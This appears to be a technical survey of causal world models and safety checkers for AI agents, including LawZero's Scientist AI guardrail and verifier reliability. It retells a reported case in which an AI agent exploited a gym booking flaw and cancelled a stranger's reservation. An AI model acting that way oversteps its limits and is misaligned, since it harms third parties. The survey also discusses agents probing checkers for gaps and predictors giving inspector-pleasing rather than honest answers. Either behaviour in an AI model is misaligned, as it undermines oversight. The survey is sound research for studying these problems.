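### The error that more logs cannot remove

Song and Cai's proof that a hidden factor leaves a fixed error rests on an exact split of the prediction error. Let R be the average squared error once the agent acts, F_obs the best possible predictor learned from passive logs, and F_causal the true average result of the action. Then

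R(F_obs) = R(F_causal) + E‖F_causal − F_obs‖²

Collecting more logs does not shrink the last term, because F_obs is already the best that logs can provide. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, this term equals γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's influence and Vμ measures how far the factor's expected contribution shifts when the agent sets the action instead of observing it.

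Such an error is easy to miss in the hospital example. A predictor based on the records without severity estimates that 58% of treated patients recover, but 70% would recover if everyone got the drug. The extra squared error is 0.12², or 0.0144. Chance alone contributes 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the predictor's total error is about 7% above the minimum. It would look nearly perfect on most accuracy scores, even though it ranks the drug below no treatment.

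Errors can grow as they pass between modules. If each of two later modules doubles the change it receives, a bias of 1 becomes a bias of 4, and the squared error rises from 1 to 16. The causal model's errors pass along the same arrows, so Song and Cai can guarantee an advantage only when the hidden factor's effect outweighs those errors. For that guarantee to hold in the hospital, where there is only one outcome to predict, the causal model's estimates would have to be within 12 percentage points of the truth. A badly estimated causal model can do worse than a plain predictor even if all its arrows are correct.

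In Song and Cai's artificial test system, increasing the hidden factor's strength from 0 to 1 raised the plain predictor's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at about 0.04. They built the system to match their theory, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not show how strong hidden factors are in real agents' tasks. In another test, the causal model's advantage fell by 48% as the observed action revealed more about the hidden factor.

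### How many trials it takes to find the arrows

Causal Compose learns its graph from earlier runs. When an action in one module precedes a matching change in another, the program counts this as evidence for an arrow. Song and Cai calculate how many trials per arrow are enough to find every true one:

N ≥ log(|E|/δ) / (qr)

|E| is the number of true arrows, and δ is the accepted chance of missing at least one. In each trial, q is the lowest probability that the action takes place, and r is the lowest probability that the program then detects the response. A single trial therefore reveals a given true arrow with probability at least qr, and N independent trials all miss it with probability at most (1 − qr)^N, which is less than e^(−Nqr). Adding this up over all the arrows gives the formula. With 10 arrows, δ = 5%, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, it requires 14 trials per arrow.

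The bound covers missed arrows but not false ones. In the text, Song and Cai ask for a response that follows the action repeatedly and with a consistent delay, but the rule in their proof keeps an arrow after a single match. Suppose unrelated changes coincide by chance in 5% of trials. The program would then have a 51% chance of keeping a given false arrow after 14 trials, and a 76% chance after 28. Ten modules have 90 possible arrows. If 10 of those are real, 14 trials each would add about 41 false ones.

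With more trials, the program finds more of the true arrows but also adds more false ones, unless it applies a stricter rule. False arrows would make the gate require unnecessary prerequisites or predict conflicts that never happen, so the system would send back good actions. But in one test with 140 recorded runs, the program recovered the reference graph with no false or missing arrows.

The proof also requires the trials to be real interventions, while Causal Compose counts the agent's actions. If a hidden factor both prompts the agent to act and changes the other module, the action and the change will keep coinciding, and more trials will not expose the mistake. Choosing some actions at random would expose it, where the shop can tolerate that.

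### What the agent tests can support

Song and Cai tested the system in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| World model | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Learned from past sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
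| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| Causal Compose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

Causal Compose had the highest score in every column, but the samples are small. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, of which the agent without a world model solved 56 and the agent with the true causal graph solved 57. Causal Compose's percentage corresponds to about 66 tasks but not to a whole number, so it is probably an average over several runs. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its lead over the agent without a world model is about −4 to +20 points. Its lead over the sequence model is larger, at 12 points, and the interval just excludes zero.

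The τ-bench figures are weaker still. Song and Cai give no task counts, but many of the percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 tasks in each domain. If so, Causal Compose solved three or four more retail tasks than the agent without a world model, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +47 percentage points. Its retail lead over the true causal graph is half a task. Song and Cai advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

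The true graph also helped surprisingly little in the ALFWorld column. An agent with the correct graph did worse than one whose graph came from data, which suggests that knowing the causes was not the main factor. Causal Compose also checks prerequisites and reports mismatches after each action, and these steps may account for most of its gain.

A smaller test supports this reading. Song and Cai highlighted the current goal in the prompt without changing the causal graph. On τ-bench, the success rate rose from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for an agent with a learned graph. These figures are consistent with a test of 20 tasks, where the gains would be six tasks and three tasks. Chance could easily produce a gain of three in a test that size, but a gain of six is near the limit of what it could plausibly produce. An agent with no causal graph might have gained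 as much from the highlighting, so the result does not show that the graph helped.

Wu and Lu (2026) report a similar pattern in *CauProphet*. Their agent keeps a written set of causal hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. In a simulated drone adventure, it survived better than two ordinary agents in all three scenarios. It did worse when the researchers removed the parts that store, apply and compare hypotheses but kept the tools for causal calculation. Each result is an average of only three runs, and because the researchers removed several parts at once, the test cannot show which parts mattered.

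Causal Compose costs little to run. In the retail tasks, it needed 16.8 model calls per run, compared with 15.8 for the sequence model, which added less than a tenth of a cent. Even a modest real improvement would justify that cost, but improvement may be harder to achieve with better agents. Chen and Chen's Qwen-27B agent completed 81.3% of its ALFWorld games without predictions, leaving far fewer failures for a causal check to prevent.

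### Chimera's forecasts in a simulated shop

Akarlar's pricing agent, Chimera, checks each proposal with fixed rules and a forecast. Every week its language model, GPT-4o, drafts three plans for the price and the advertising budget. A rule checker tests them against limits such as a minimum margin of 15%, a maximum price of $150 and a weekly advertising budget of $5,000. It can repair a plan, for example by reducing a 60% price rise to the permitted 50%. A causal model then forecasts how each plan would change profit and customer trust, and GPT-4o picks one.

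The forecasts come from a *causal forest*, a large set of decision trees that estimates how the effect of an action varies with circumstances. Each tree sorts past cases into groups with similar conditions, and the forest compares the results of different actions within those groups. For a plan *a* in a shop whose present state is *s*, it estimates

τ(a, s) = E[Y | do(A = a), S = s] − E[Y | do(A = a₀), S = s]

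where *a*₀ means changing nothing and Y is the change in profit or trust. In an example from the paper, the forest predicts $2,840 more profit and a fall of 0.012 in trust, with confidence scores of 0.83 and 0.91. The language model is free to disregard this. Qian and colleagues saw agents do so with accurate simulations, which they overrode with overconfident reasoning of their own.

The fairest test gave all three versions of the agent the same instruction, to maximise long-term profit while maintaining trust. Trust started at 0.70.

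| Agent | Profit over 52 weeks | Average week | Weekly standard deviation | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | $1.34 million | $25,749 | $10,437 | 0.65 |
| With the rule checker | $1.69 million | $32,479 | $7,184 | 0.68 |
| With rules and causal forecasts (Chimera) | $1.89 million | $36,308 | $5,875 | 0.77 |

The rules account for $350,000 of the $550,000 improvement and the forecasts for the other $200,000. The forecasts also seem to have made profits steadier, and only the agent with forecasts ended the year with more trust than it started with.

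Akarlar used one fixed random seed for these single runs, so every agent faced the same market conditions, but the runs don't show how the results would vary under others. GPT-4o also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so a repeat in the same market would have turned out differently. Five more Chimera runs with the neutral instruction, changing only how much the forecasts valued trust, give some idea of the spread. Profits ranged from $1.97 million to $2.22 million, with the lowest at the middle setting. That range is wider than the $200,000 gap in the main test. But all six Chimera runs beat the agent with rules alone, so the forecasts probably did help.

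The tests with one-sided instructions are weaker evidence because, as with the volume goal, only Chimera's prompt also asked for a balance of profit and trust. When the instructions favoured high margins, the language model alone made $1.62 million and lost much of its customers' trust, while Chimera made $1.96 million and gained trust. Akarlar concludes that Chimera can resist a badly chosen goal, but Chimera had a better goal as well as better tools. The paper also gives two different figures for the trust that the language model alone lost in the margin test, 48.6% and 32.8%.

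It is also doubtful that the forecasts helped because they were causal. The forest learned from 25,000 simulated episodes. Even if each lasted only a week, that would be about 480 years of trading, far more than any real shop could supply. The forest's training data recorded everything that demand in the simulator depends on (price, trust, advertising and season), so an ordinary forecasting model trained on the same episodes would have estimated the same quantity. Akarlar did not test one, so the results support giving a pricing agent a good forecast but do not show that the forecast has to be causal. In a real shop, managers might cut prices when they hear that a competitor is about to open nearby. If the sales records left out that reason, the forest would wrongly attribute the loss of customers to the price cuts.

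Akarlar also presents a formal proof of safety, which covers only the rule checker. The proof uses TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and the steps between them. Its companion program can explore every state that a description allows. Here it examined about 174 million states, 7.6 million of them distinct, and found none that broke the limits on margin, price, advertising and the weekly increase in advertising. The description allowed four price changes (−50%, 0%, +20% and +60%) and six levels of advertising over 52 weeks. The search did not cover other values, such as a 35% price rise, but the repair arithmetic is simple enough that they would probably pass too.

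The proof does not cover the forest's forecasts, the language model's choices or the shop's profits, so a plan that stays within every limit can still lose money. At the lowest permitted price, about $57.50, the shop earns $7.50 on each item. With $3,000 of fixed costs and $5,000 of advertising, it must sell 1,067 items a week to break even. Only the forecasts could reveal such a loss in advance, and Chimera has no way to refer the decision to a person when their confidence is low.

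### Letting predictions rule plans out but not in

A system can also use predictions without relying on them to approve actions. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner that keeps the agent's observations separate from a model's predictions. Suppose a household robot has to cool an apple and put it in the microwave. A language model drafts several plans, each with a list of facts it depends on, such as "the apple is on the table" or "the microwave is open".

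For each unknown fact, a predictor estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is close to one half or the uncertainty is high, the robot goes and checks, and the program adds the answer to its list of observed facts. Otherwise, the program records a prediction in a separate list and drops every plan that conflicts with it. The predictor uses only observed facts as inputs, so it never bases one prediction on another.

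Before the robot acts, a verifier tests the best remaining plan against the observed facts and whatever follows from them logically. A plan that needs the apple to be on the table fails if the program has only predicted that it is there. Wrong predictions can therefore eliminate a good plan or waste time, but they cannot get a bad plan approved. Qu states this as a bound:

P(the plan can be carried out) ≥ 1 − Σ ε_p

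The sum is over the facts the robot looked up, and ε_p is the chance that it misread fact *p*. If it looked up five facts and had at most a 1% chance of misreading each, the plan has at least a 95% chance of being feasible. The formula does not include the predictor's errors. The guarantee assumes that the robot's initial observations are correct and that the verifier never approves an infeasible plan when its facts are right.

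The second assumption requires the verifier to know what each action does. That is reasonable in ALFWorld, where putting an apple in the fridge always cools it. In the hospital, the system could and should look up a patient's severity and allergies before approving the drug. But nobody can look up whether the patient will recover, because that depends on the action itself. Qu's method protects a plan from false beliefs about the present, but predicting the plan's effects still requires a causal model.

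In the most useful test, Qu removed the verifier and let the planner act on predictions. The failure rate in ALFWorld rose from 2% to 9%, or from roughly 3 to 12 of the 134 tasks, which is more than chance would easily explain. The number of times the agent had to replan rose from three to six. When Qu kept the verifier but removed the rule for deciding when to look, the failure rate rose only to 4%.

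The main result is less informative, because the full system completed 98.7% of the ALFWorld tasks and its strongest competitor 98.3%, a difference of about half a task. The system started at 88% and needed three or four rounds of learning from its failures to reach about 98%. In ScienceWorld, a game of simple laboratory experiments, it scored 58.6 on unfamiliar tasks, against 54.8 for the best alternative.

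### Predictions that the generator writes itself

A language model could also predict the effects of its own proposals, so developers would not need to build a separate model. In Chen and Chen's experiments in ALFWorld, however, such predictions barely changed the quality of single decisions.

The models did use the predictions. When Chen and Chen reversed the true outcomes in the notes, so that possible actions appeared to fail and impossible ones to succeed, accuracy dropped by 7.5 to 9.8 points. In one case, Llama-8B was already at a rubbish bin, with the CD it needed in front of it. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 out of 9 and going to the bin at 6.82. Then it predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, and raised its rating of that move to 7.47. A note with the true outcome, that nothing happens, lowered the rating to 5.04.

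Llama-8B described 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. Two larger models, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, did so for only about a quarter, but their warnings were largely redundant. Qwen-27B's predictions flagged the impossible action in 84% of the decisions where the model had already ranked it last, but in only 62% of the others. The ranking and the predictions drew on the same knowledge, so the predictions were less reliable in the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

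Predictions from another model helped only when that model had more knowledge. Qwen-27B's notes, which had helped Llama-8B, did not help Gemma-31B, and Llama-8B's notes lowered the accuracy of both larger models by about 3 points. When Chen and Chen kept each model's own notes and used the game itself to correct only the prediction of whether the action would work, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by about 2 points for the others. Asking the models to check that prediction themselves produced no reliable gain.

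Over whole games, self-written predictions helped Qwen-27B as much as true ones did. It completed 90.3% of games with self-written predictions and 88.8% with true ones. The self-written predictions worked mostly as reminders, and when the agent followed a prediction of where an object would be, the object was there only 32% of the time. Shuffling the notes among the options reduced success to 76.1%. A higher completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a world model predicts well. Tests of systems like Causal Compose would be more convincing if they included a comparison agent whose notes only restate the goal and the known facts.

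These results come from one game and three open models of modest size, with a single run for each whole-game condition. Larger models may predict better, but part of the problem does not depend on model size, because an agent can learn what is in a closed cupboard only by opening it. In 572 of the decisions, the best move was to search a place the agent had not yet seen. In those decisions, true observations raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3 and +2 points.

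## General-purpose predictors as checkers

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a news report about an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the list. The man told the agent to restore that person's place, but it couldn't.

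A causal checker built for a shop or a database would not have helped, because it does not model gym bookings. An agent that can use any website needs a checker that can predict the effects of almost any action. One proposal is to train a single predictor with a broad model of the world and use it to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design of this kind called Scientist AI.

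### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides Scientist AI into two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories that could explain the available data. An *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X.

Each theory T gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than a rival must fit the data 1,024 times better to draw level. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

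P(Y | X, data) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) P(T | data)

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate this sum. The world model can generate as many synthetic training examples for the network as the computing budget allows.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. Ordinary training might produce a model that matches only the second theory and predicts no risk, while averaging the two gives a 20% chance of harm.

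Scientist AI treats ambiguous safety rules in the same way. For example, a rule against harming other people may or may not forbid cancelling someone's place in a gym class. The system estimates the probability that an action breaks the rule, taking into account the plausible interpretations, and vetoes the action if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which vetoes any action that is harmful under any plausible interpretation. If an interpretation with a weight of 10% forbids the cancellation and the others allow it, the probability of breaking the rule is 10%. A threshold of 20% would let the cancellation through, but the stricter test would block it.

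### Hypotheses, claims and facts

LawZero's 2026 work divides the labour differently, between a component that proposes hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator that assigns probabilities to them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first component a generator, but it is part of the checker and separate from the agent whose actions need checking. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the *Explainer* and the estimator the *Predictor*. The design can tolerate some misleading arguments from the Explainer, because they affect the answer only through the probabilities that the Predictor assigns to each statement.

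The training data also has to separate facts from claims. If a doctor at the hospital wrote, "This drug harms patients," the dataset would record that the doctor wrote those words on a certain date. Whether the drug harms patients remains unknown, and the Explainer must include that harm among the possible reasons for the note. Another is that the doctor mostly saw severe cases. LawZero calls this separation *contextualization*. It is supposed to let the Predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' opinions or imitating their goals.

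The other main requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. To remove that incentive, training uses a fixed dataset and excludes whatever happens after the Predictor releases an answer. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on their accuracy in use.

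The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, which it does by treating the release of an answer as an intervention. Some questions then have several correct answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will probably fail can start the run that ruins it, while a reassuring forecast can keep the bank open. The surrounding program, called the *scaffold*, has to choose between such answers by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, accurately forecasting the effects of an answer is still an open problem.

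### The guardrail condition

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event H in two cases. In one, the system releases its answer *q*. In the other, it releases nothing. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold withhold the answer if

logit Q(H | c, do(release *q*)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)) ≥ α

Q is the Predictor's estimate, c is the context, and α is a threshold that the designers choose. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Negative differences count as zero. When the condition holds, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number, which can trigger a safe fallback.

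In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets "noprediction". The formula also requires the probability of harm if the system releases nothing, which the example omits. If that probability is 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3.7. If it is 29%, the increase is only 0.05, and the system would probably release the answer.

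Using log-odds also makes the rule much stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. An increase in risk from 0.1% to 1% counts as 2.3, while an increase from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4. With α set at 1, the system would block the first answer, which adds 0.9 percentage points, and release the second, which adds 10. This suits very unlikely catastrophes but poorly suits a hospital ward where half the patients are already in danger.

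The rule also assumes that giving no answer is the safe choice. It may not be safe for a patient who needs treatment today, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

Lu and Bengio extend the idea from answers to actions. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The scaffold could then allow the patch, require more checks, ask a person or fall back on a safer option. This use matters most for a checker, but the formal safety result covers only the Predictor, and Lu and Bengio leave the safety of agents built around it to future work.

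### What the safety result assumes

The result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the network's settings are random, before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can calculate C or R directly.

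The inequality requires only that C is finite and that training cannot reach a Predictor that the random starting point rules out. It is harder to determine whether C × R is small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it must wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the theorem does not rely on independence. This matters because a single misconception could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a hundred treated growing emotional dependence as harmless, R could be close to 1%. They accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous and argue that it should be rare, but they do not measure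 how often it occurs.

The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. They could still become more common if they happened to have features that training does favour.

The wider safety argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting beliefs to steer the predictions, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the hazard. The second assumption is needed because the result measures risk by the best conclusions the data support. If the records contain no evidence that a drug is toxic, a perfectly honest Predictor will approve it.

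The remaining assumption is that individually safe answers are also safe together. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, raising a 0.1% risk to about 13%.

The result does not cover deliberate misuse or honest one-off mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

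### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Bengio co-authored, proposes a related family of systems that require a proof where Scientist AI gives an estimate. These systems have three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

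They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, since testers may miss a failure. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

The framework sets a higher standard than Scientist AI's guardrail. Other people must be able to audit the verifier's result, and the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. In the gym case, the world model would have to include the other customers, and the specification would have to protect their places.

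Proofs of this kind are much easier for the software around an agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action, and proves that the program between it and the outside world still enforces set boundaries. The proof covers PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. It doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do, but it also doesn't establish whether a permitted action is harmful. If the boundaries allowed an agent to cancel gym bookings, the program would let it cancel a stranger's booking. LeanGuard's policy checks have the same limit.

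### What exists so far

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Learning weighted causal theories from data | Tested on small theories in single domains, according to the 2025 paper |
| Language model fine-tuned as a guardrail | Short-term plan in the 2025 paper |
| Contextualization | A list of requirements, with no finished algorithm |
| Predictor trained from scratch | In development; the 2026 paper reports no experiments |
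| Safety bound for the Predictor | Proved under its assumptions, with C and R unknown |
| Guaranteed safe AI for open-ended actions | A research agenda; the PocketFlow proof covers only the surrounding software |

Scientist AI as a whole is therefore still a theory, but Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test parts of it. Researchers could check whether the Predictor distinguishes a fact from someone's claim of that fact by asking it about both. They could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would show that R is not small, though finding none would not prove that R is small.

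### Learning causes without acting

One objection is that a system cannot learn what causes what by observation alone. For example, the hospital's records on sleep, pain and appetite fitted three causal graphs equally well. Agents trained by trial and error can run an experiment to find out which graph is correct, but the Predictor cannot because it never acts.

Bengio and colleagues reply that someone has to run experiments, but it need not be the AI. Scientist AI would suggest the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty the most, and people would carry them out and add the results to the data. If the three graphs were equally likely, a conclusive trial of the sleeping aid would provide 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information needed to identify the right one. The training data would also include past experiments and human writing about causes, much of which is correct.

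Until someone runs the trial, the Predictor can report its uncertainty. The three graphs predict that 32%, 50% and 50% of patients, respectively, would eat little if everyone slept well. Weighting the graphs equally would give an answer of 44%. None of the graphs gives that figure, but averaging them avoids false confidence in any one.

This answers the claim that the predictor itself must act, but the practical problem remains and is worst for new kinds of action. The 2026 paper assumes that every future event follows a mechanism already at work in the past. Even if so, perhaps nobody has run the experiment that reveals the mechanism, and an agent waiting for approval may need an answer in seconds. The Predictor would then have to give an intermediate probability, and the system would either block many harmless actions or accept more risk.

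### Specifying harm

Someone also has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a formal rule against harming people must define both harm and causation, and that neither is easy to formalise in general. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to the designers, and concede that a definition able to withstand determined attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

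They reply that H does not have to be that good, because training never optimises the Predictor against it. Designers can describe H in ordinary language, and the Predictor can allow for several readings. This is a fair defence of the Predictor, but the agent under supervision may still find gaps in the definition. If it keeps revising a blocked plan until something passes, it is in effect searching for harms that the definition missed. A definition that listed deaths, injuries and large financial losses would not have protected the first person on the gym's waiting list.

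### Faults in common with the agent

A learned predictor may also have the same blind spots as the models it checks. The risk is greatest for the short-term version, which is a fine-tuned language model. In the long term, LawZero plans to train the Predictor from scratch on contextualized data, so it does not inherit a language model's habits of imitation and flattery. However, contextualization cannot supply facts that the sources leave out, such as how ill the hospital's patients were.

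The Predictor's answers also might not reflect what it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one to which a system assigns the highest probability, and points out that rewarding true answers in training does not necessarily produce honesty. Developers can reward true answers only where they know the truth. A model that gives the answer a human inspector would reach could receive the same rewards as an honest one, and then give wrong answers about harms that inspectors cannot see.

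Bengio and colleagues respond that the Explainer has to output its reasons in words and that the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons feed into the final answer. Training would penalise a plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it never outputs in words.

For these reasons, Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one safeguard alongside ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and human review. In the gym case, a simple check that customers can cancel only their own bookings would have stopped the agent, regardless of how a predictor assessed the plan.

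## How much reliability a check adds

A checker's *true acceptance rate* (T) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false acceptance rate* (F) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The probability that an accepted answer is correct depends on T, F and p, the share of the generator's answers that are correct before any check.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. The checker has a T of 95% and an F of 10%.

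| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 accepted answers, 760 are correct, or 97.4%. In general,

share of accepted answers that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The check lowers the error rate users see from 20% to 2.6%, but it leaves 22% of the questions unanswered. A little over a sixth of the rejected answers were correct.

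When the generator is weaker, a larger share of the answers the same checker accepts are wrong. If only 40% of 1,000 answers are correct, the checker accepts 380 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 86.4% of the accepted answers are correct. The check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, here 9.5. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 38:1 for the stronger generator and from 2:3 to 19:3 for the weaker one. For 97.4% of the weaker generator's accepted answers to be correct, F would have to fall from 10% to 1.7%.

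When correct answers are rare, even a good checker accepts mostly wrong ones. If p, the share of answers that are correct before checking, is 1%, fewer than 9% of the accepted answers would be correct. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes this as the "contamination trap" in systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. Such a system finds the easy discoveries first, so new ones become rarer. F, the rate at which the check accepts wrong answers, then has to keep falling to hold the share of errors among accepted answers steady.

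Small error rates also add up when an agent builds on its own accepted results, as they do in step-by-step predictions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that with a weak checker, false lemmas (intermediate results) accumulate until they ruin the run.

### Sampling until an answer passes

Asking the generator again after a rejection gets more questions answered, but it doesn't make the accepted answers more reliable. Each new answer has probability pT of being correct and passing, and probability (1 − p)F of being wrong and passing. Earlier rejections don't change either number, so an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

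Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct answer when the system may draw N times:

P(correct) = (pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pT + (1 − p)F

Here s is the chance that a single draw passes, and the formula counts a question with no accepted answer as a failure. With the checker from the example, it gives these results:

| Draws allowed | Generator 80% accurate | Generator 40% accurate |
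|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 81.6% |
| No limit | 97.4% | 86.4% |

The last row gives the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that a larger computing budget cannot raise this ceiling. They had language models write short programs, used each task's standard tests as the checker, and judged the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o.

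Real questions vary in difficulty, so an answer accepted after several rejections is less trustworthy than the formula for a single p suggests, because the rejections are evidence that the question is hard. Suppose the generator is 80% accurate on half the questions and 40% accurate on the rest. Answers accepted on the first attempt are then correct 93% of the time, and those accepted on the fourth attempt 87%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline on mathematics problems. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong when a problem had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight.

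A limit on attempts therefore makes sense even if computation is free. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program accepted, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. The example shows how this can happen if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good. After one check each, the stronger generator's 1,000 answers have a net value of 760 − 200 = 560 units, while the weaker generator's have a net value of 380 − 600 = −220.

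F also changes with the generator. On one of the programming benchmarks Stroebl and colleagues used, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more reliable, because it wrote far fewer wrong programs. But a company that upgrades its generator cannot assume its checker's old error rates still hold.

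The generator can also learn during a run what gets past the checker. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a rule for when to accept a proposal. The rule compares the proposal's scores with scores from past runs where the truth is known, and accepts the proposal only if there is strong evidence that it is not wrong. This keeps the expected share of errors among accepted proposals below a chosen limit, however the generator adapts, provided the new run comes from the same kind of process as the old ones.

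### Repeating the check

Iyengar proves that when a checker makes random mistakes, running it several times and taking a majority vote can lower the ceiling on reliability. In one example, the generator is right 40% of the time. The checker always passes 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass any single check with probability 0.75, while the rest pass with probability 0.05.

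| Checks per answer | T | F | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.541 |
| Very many | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.500 |

A majority vote over enough checks accepts every convincing wrong answer, because each one wins most of the votes. Voting also rejects the unconvincing ones, but few of those passed a single check anyway. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies F by more than it multiplies T. If the wrong answers stayed the same but each correct answer passed a single check with probability 0.6, voting would raise T to 1 and the ceiling from 0.460 to 0.526.

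In real data the harm was small. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models acting as judges and assigned each check to one of them at random. On a set of mathematics problems, going from one check to nine raised F from 0.507 to 0.534 and T from 0.931 to 0.955. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, the average ceiling rose from 0.569 to 0.638. Extra checks can therefore be valuable, but a developer has to measure whether they are.

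*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more dramatic result. On the fifth of grading criteria where a model's verdict was usually wrong, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The same nine votes were used to select those criteria, which makes the zero less striking.

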